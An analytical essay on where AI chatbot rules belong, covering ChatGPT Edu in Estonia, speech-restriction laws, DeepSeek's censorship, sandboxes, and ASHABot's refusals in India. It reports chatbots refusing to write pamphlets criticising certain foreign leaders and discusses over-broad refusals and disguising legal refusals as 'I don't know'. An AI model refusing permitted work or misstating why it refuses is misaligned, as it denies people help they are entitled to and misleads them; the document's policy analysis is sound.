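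About half of Estonia's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the platform by May 2026, according to the education minister, as reported by Fintech Baltic. OpenAI counts more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in the first year, including those at universities. These figures show that people used the service, but not whether they learned more. They also give little evidence of whether the policy would hold if the government and OpenAI disagreed, because the two appear to want much the same thing.

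### Disputed history and restricted speech

History lessons in Estonia could be a harder test. Estonia regards the Soviet takeover of 1940 as an occupation, while the Russian government says Estonia joined the Soviet Union legally. Many families in Estonia speak Russian at home. Under OpenAI's policy, a pupil who asks about 1940 in Russian should learn the same facts as a classmate who asks in Estonian. The tone and examples could differ, but both pupils should read that Soviet troops entered the country in June, that only approved candidates could stand in the election that followed, and that the Russian government rejects the word "occupation".

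"Balance" is harder to check than facts. Two answers can contain the same facts and leave opposite impressions if one gives the election a paragraph and the other gives it half a sentence. Part of a curriculum's purpose is to select and emphasise facts, so a company that builds in local curricula and also promises an unchanged balance needs a way to measure balance. OpenAI's policy does not include one. Historians from both sides could agree on a list of facts in advance, and readers could then judge how much weight each answer gives those facts, without being told which version they are reading.

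Laws that restrict speech create a conflict within the policy. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave out a fact, the answer no longer has the same substance or balance. The promise to disclose omissions is in effect an exception to the promise about facts. This exception is useful because a reader who sees a notice knows to look elsewhere. But readers cannot judge from a notice how important the missing fact was, and in some countries looking elsewhere is risky.

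Restrictions can also spread beyond the country that made them. WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a test where Anthropic's Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and China's leader. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), covering the same study, reports that major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

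A Thai exile in Paris might reasonably expect a chatbot to help with such a pamphlet. If it refuses there too, a local restriction has become general without anyone voting for it. The refusals alone do not show the cause. The company might have chosen to comply with foreign laws, or trained the model to be cautious about subjects that could put users in danger. The model might also have learned from text in which criticism of these leaders was rare because censors had removed it.

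China's content rules for generative AI are written to apply locally, but their effect abroad depends on whether developers restrict the app, the model or both. The interim measures, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", and exempt those not offered to the public there. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users in other countries saw its app begin to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and then delete the answer. People who ran the model on their own computers avoided that filter, but the model still refused some questions or gave the Chinese government's view.

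These tests were informal. A proper comparison would put the same questions in the same language to the same version of the model, served inside and outside China. Still, the difference between the app and the downloaded model illustrates why the choice between in-context and in-weight adaptation matters. An operator can switch off a filter in other countries, but a restriction trained into the model stays with it wherever it is deployed. Developers who have to follow a local speech law should therefore apply the restriction through a filter or prompt if they can.

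Outsiders find it hard to learn what governments have asked AI companies for. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, reports that the Oversight Board made freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on AI companies, and that all five refused. Asare-Kyei is a member of the Board, which Meta created and funds, and Meta competes with OpenAI. Readers may therefore question the Board's impartiality, but that would not change the fact that the governments refused.

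An auditor could check some of OpenAI's promises by comparing answers, without any documents. Suppose the auditor asks ChatGPT 200 factual questions from Paris and from Abu Dhabi, and 40 of the Abu Dhabi answers lack an important fact that the Paris answers contain. Chatbot answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor also compares two sets of answers from Paris and finds 10 such gaps. About 30 of the Abu Dhabi omissions are therefore due to location. If 24 answers carry a notice, OpenAI has disclosed roughly 80 percent of those 30 omissions. The audit would not show whether the law required the omissions or whether an official had asked for them.

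### Trying a rule in one place first

Governments can also try out a service, or a rule for it, in a few places before deciding on a wider policy. In the EU's regulatory sandboxes, for example, a developer and a national authority agree on a plan, and the developer then trains or tests the system under supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The plan may include tests in real conditions. To avoid fragmentation, the European Commission will set common principles for how countries run their sandboxes.

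Other countries can learn from a sandbox only if someone publishes the results. Under the AI Act, national authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, at least in summary. The detailed report on an individual project becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. A developer whose system failed in Portugal has little reason to agree, even though the report on that failure might be the most useful one for Spain.

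China has used local trials on a larger scale. In 2021, eight government bodies named 92 experiment bases for governing a society that uses AI. Ten were general, and 82 specialised in a field such as education or care for the elderly. The aim is to observe AI's social effects in real places before setting national policy. Local trials suit a country whose local governments face different problems. A city with many elderly residents may care most about whether a monitoring system prevents falls, while one that wants to attract technology companies may count how many firms adopt AI.

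Such differences also make a policy's results harder to apply elsewhere, which is the same transportability problem that arises with treatments. If the first city reports fewer falls and the second reports more firms, nobody can tell which approach worked better. Places that apply to host an experiment may also have keener officials or more money for staff than other places. For a result to be useful elsewhere, each base would have to report some common measures, describe the staff and institutions involved, and say what went wrong.

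National officials can learn from one city without a formal experiment. The dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan seems to have made them more worried about jobs, and a draft national standard came within months of the night Baidu's cars stopped on the city's main roads. Such events attract attention, but a formal trial is a better way to learn.

Estonia's gradual rollout offered a chance to measure the effect of ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI says that the University of Tartu and Stanford University are helping to study how AI affects the learning of 20,000 students. In May 2026, about half of the upper secondary students were on the new platform, and the rest were due to join that summer. If officials chose the early schools at random, researchers could compare students of the same age in early and late schools. If the keenest schools went first, the comparison would overstate the platform's benefits. Once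 all the students have joined, no comparison group will remain in Estonia.

### A question about a baby's sex

One of ASHABot's rules illustrates these problems. The chatbot answers from official health documents. Dennison and colleagues report that it rejects queries about an unborn baby's sex because Indian law prohibits disclosing it. India passed the law in 1994 to prevent families from aborting female foetuses after a scan.

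ASHABot does not read scans, so it cannot determine the sex of an unborn baby. But it could help someone find a clinic willing to break the law, or repeat a folk belief about the shape of the mother's belly that a family might act on. The prohibition makes sense for the chatbot, but a filter that rejected every question mentioning a baby's sex would go much too far.

| Question from a health worker in Rajasthan | Appropriate response |
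|---|---|
| Where can this woman find out if it is a boy? | Refuse and mention the law |
| Am I allowed to tell a family the sex? | Explain the law |
| What does the state pay if the baby is a girl? | Answer from the scheme's documents |
| Is it the mother's fault if she has only daughters? | Explain that the father's sperm determines the sex |

Only the first question could lead to the harm the law is meant to prevent. Refusing to answer the third would keep a family from learning about money the state offers partly to encourage people to value girls. The last question matters because relatives sometimes blame women for having daughters.

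If the developers took ASHABot to another country, they should keep the aim of the rule, because no health service anywhere should help families select against girls. They should usually drop the refusal to discuss the sex of the fetus. Many British hospitals tell parents the sex at a mid-pregnancy scan if they ask, so a chatbot that refused to discuss it there would annoy people and protect very few. The decision is harder in a country where many families prefer sons but the law allows disclosure. The developers might be right to refuse there too, but they would be making health policy, so they should at least consult the health ministry and organisations that represent women.

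The refusal should depend on where the patient is, not on the language of the question. A rule based on language would wrongly refuse a Hindi speaker in Leicester, who is outside Indian law, and wrongly answer an English speaker in Jaipur, who is subject to it. The refusal should also go in the Indian service's prompt or filter, since a model trained to refuse would do so in Leicester too.

AI services should state the reason for a refusal everywhere they are deployed. In the field study by Ramjee and colleagues, health workers came to trust ASHABot partly because it replied "I don't know" when it had no answer. If it gave the same reply when refusing for legal reasons, it would mislead them and waste the time of the nurses who receive its unanswered questions. Naming the law would also let a worker explain the refusal to the family.

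Such honesty matters especially because the workers treat ASHABot as an authority. Its welcome messages mention the state health ministry, and one worker said that "whatever the government says is correct". Another worker spoke to two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile. She showed them ASHABot's answer, which explained that irregular periods were a temporary side effect, and both came for the injection the next morning. But Ramjee and colleagues warn that official guidelines can stress the benefits of contraception and play down its side effects, in which case a chatbot limited to official documents would do the same.

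Official documents can also be wrong. In the pilot, testers asked 374 questions and marked nine answers as inaccurate. Three of these errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses, and doctors had to correct them. A local rule that a health chatbot must use official sources therefore needs to be paired with a general rule that the service must describe known risks and let doctors correct mistakes.

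Privacy should also be protected everywhere. One health worker avoided asking ASHABot about domestic violence because she feared someone would trace the question to her. Ramjee and colleagues kept workers' conversations from their supervisors, but they expect a government might want to use such a chatbot to monitor staff. Monitoring would become more tempting as more workers used the chatbot. Microsoft says that 869 workers had joined, all in one district, and that the long-term goal is to reach all one million in India.

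### Assigning a rule to a level

To decide where a rule belongs, a developer or legislator can ask whether the harm and the right measure vary from place to place. If the harm is the same everywhere, the aim should be general. OpenAI's red lines rest on this idea, since persecution is no more acceptable in one country than in another. If the right measure depends on local facts, the general rule should set the aim and let people who know the place choose the measure. Article 10(4) works roughly this way, with one duty for the whole EU and different data for each setting.

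It also matters whether the people affected can find out about a rule and challenge it. OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions addresses whether people can find out, and Ramjee and colleagues ask who is accountable for a chatbot's mistakes and whose values should have priority. Neither source makes this a test for local rules, but the UAE and ASHABot cases suggest it should be one. A local rule deserves more deference if citizens can challenge it in court or vote out the government that made it.

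Appealing to the service itself does little good unless it has staff to handle appeals. Of the 264 questions that ASHABot passed on to nurses, only 19 received an answer that at least three nurses agreed on, after an average of 59 hours. A company that handled appeals against refusals in a similar way would offer users little remedy.

Finally, a local rule should have no effect outside its territory. This test comes from the cases of the pamphlets and the downloaded DeepSeek model, not from any of the policies. The table applies the other three tests to some of the rules discussed so far.

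| Rule | Is the harm the same everywhere? | Does the measure depend on the place? | Who can challenge it? | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not help with mass surveillance | Yes | Hardly | Courts in some countries | General |
| Use data that suit the setting | Yes | Yes | Regulators and courts | General duty, local data |
| Follow the state's lesson-plan format | No | Yes | Teachers, through the state | Local |
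| Do not help find out a baby's sex | No | Yes | Indian courts and voters | Local, with the reason stated |
| Do not criticise the ruler | No | Only because of the law | Often nobody | Local at most, with a notice |

Even people who accept the tests will disagree about the last row. Someone who believes in universal rights may think that a company should leave a country rather than enforce such a law. A supporter of national control may reply that foreign companies have no right to choose which laws to obey. Whether staying helps users depends largely on what they would have instead. If the alternative is a domestic chatbot that leaves out the same facts without a notice, staying and disclosing the omissions probably serves them better. If they can already reach an uncensored service, a censored version from a well-known company mostly helps the government.
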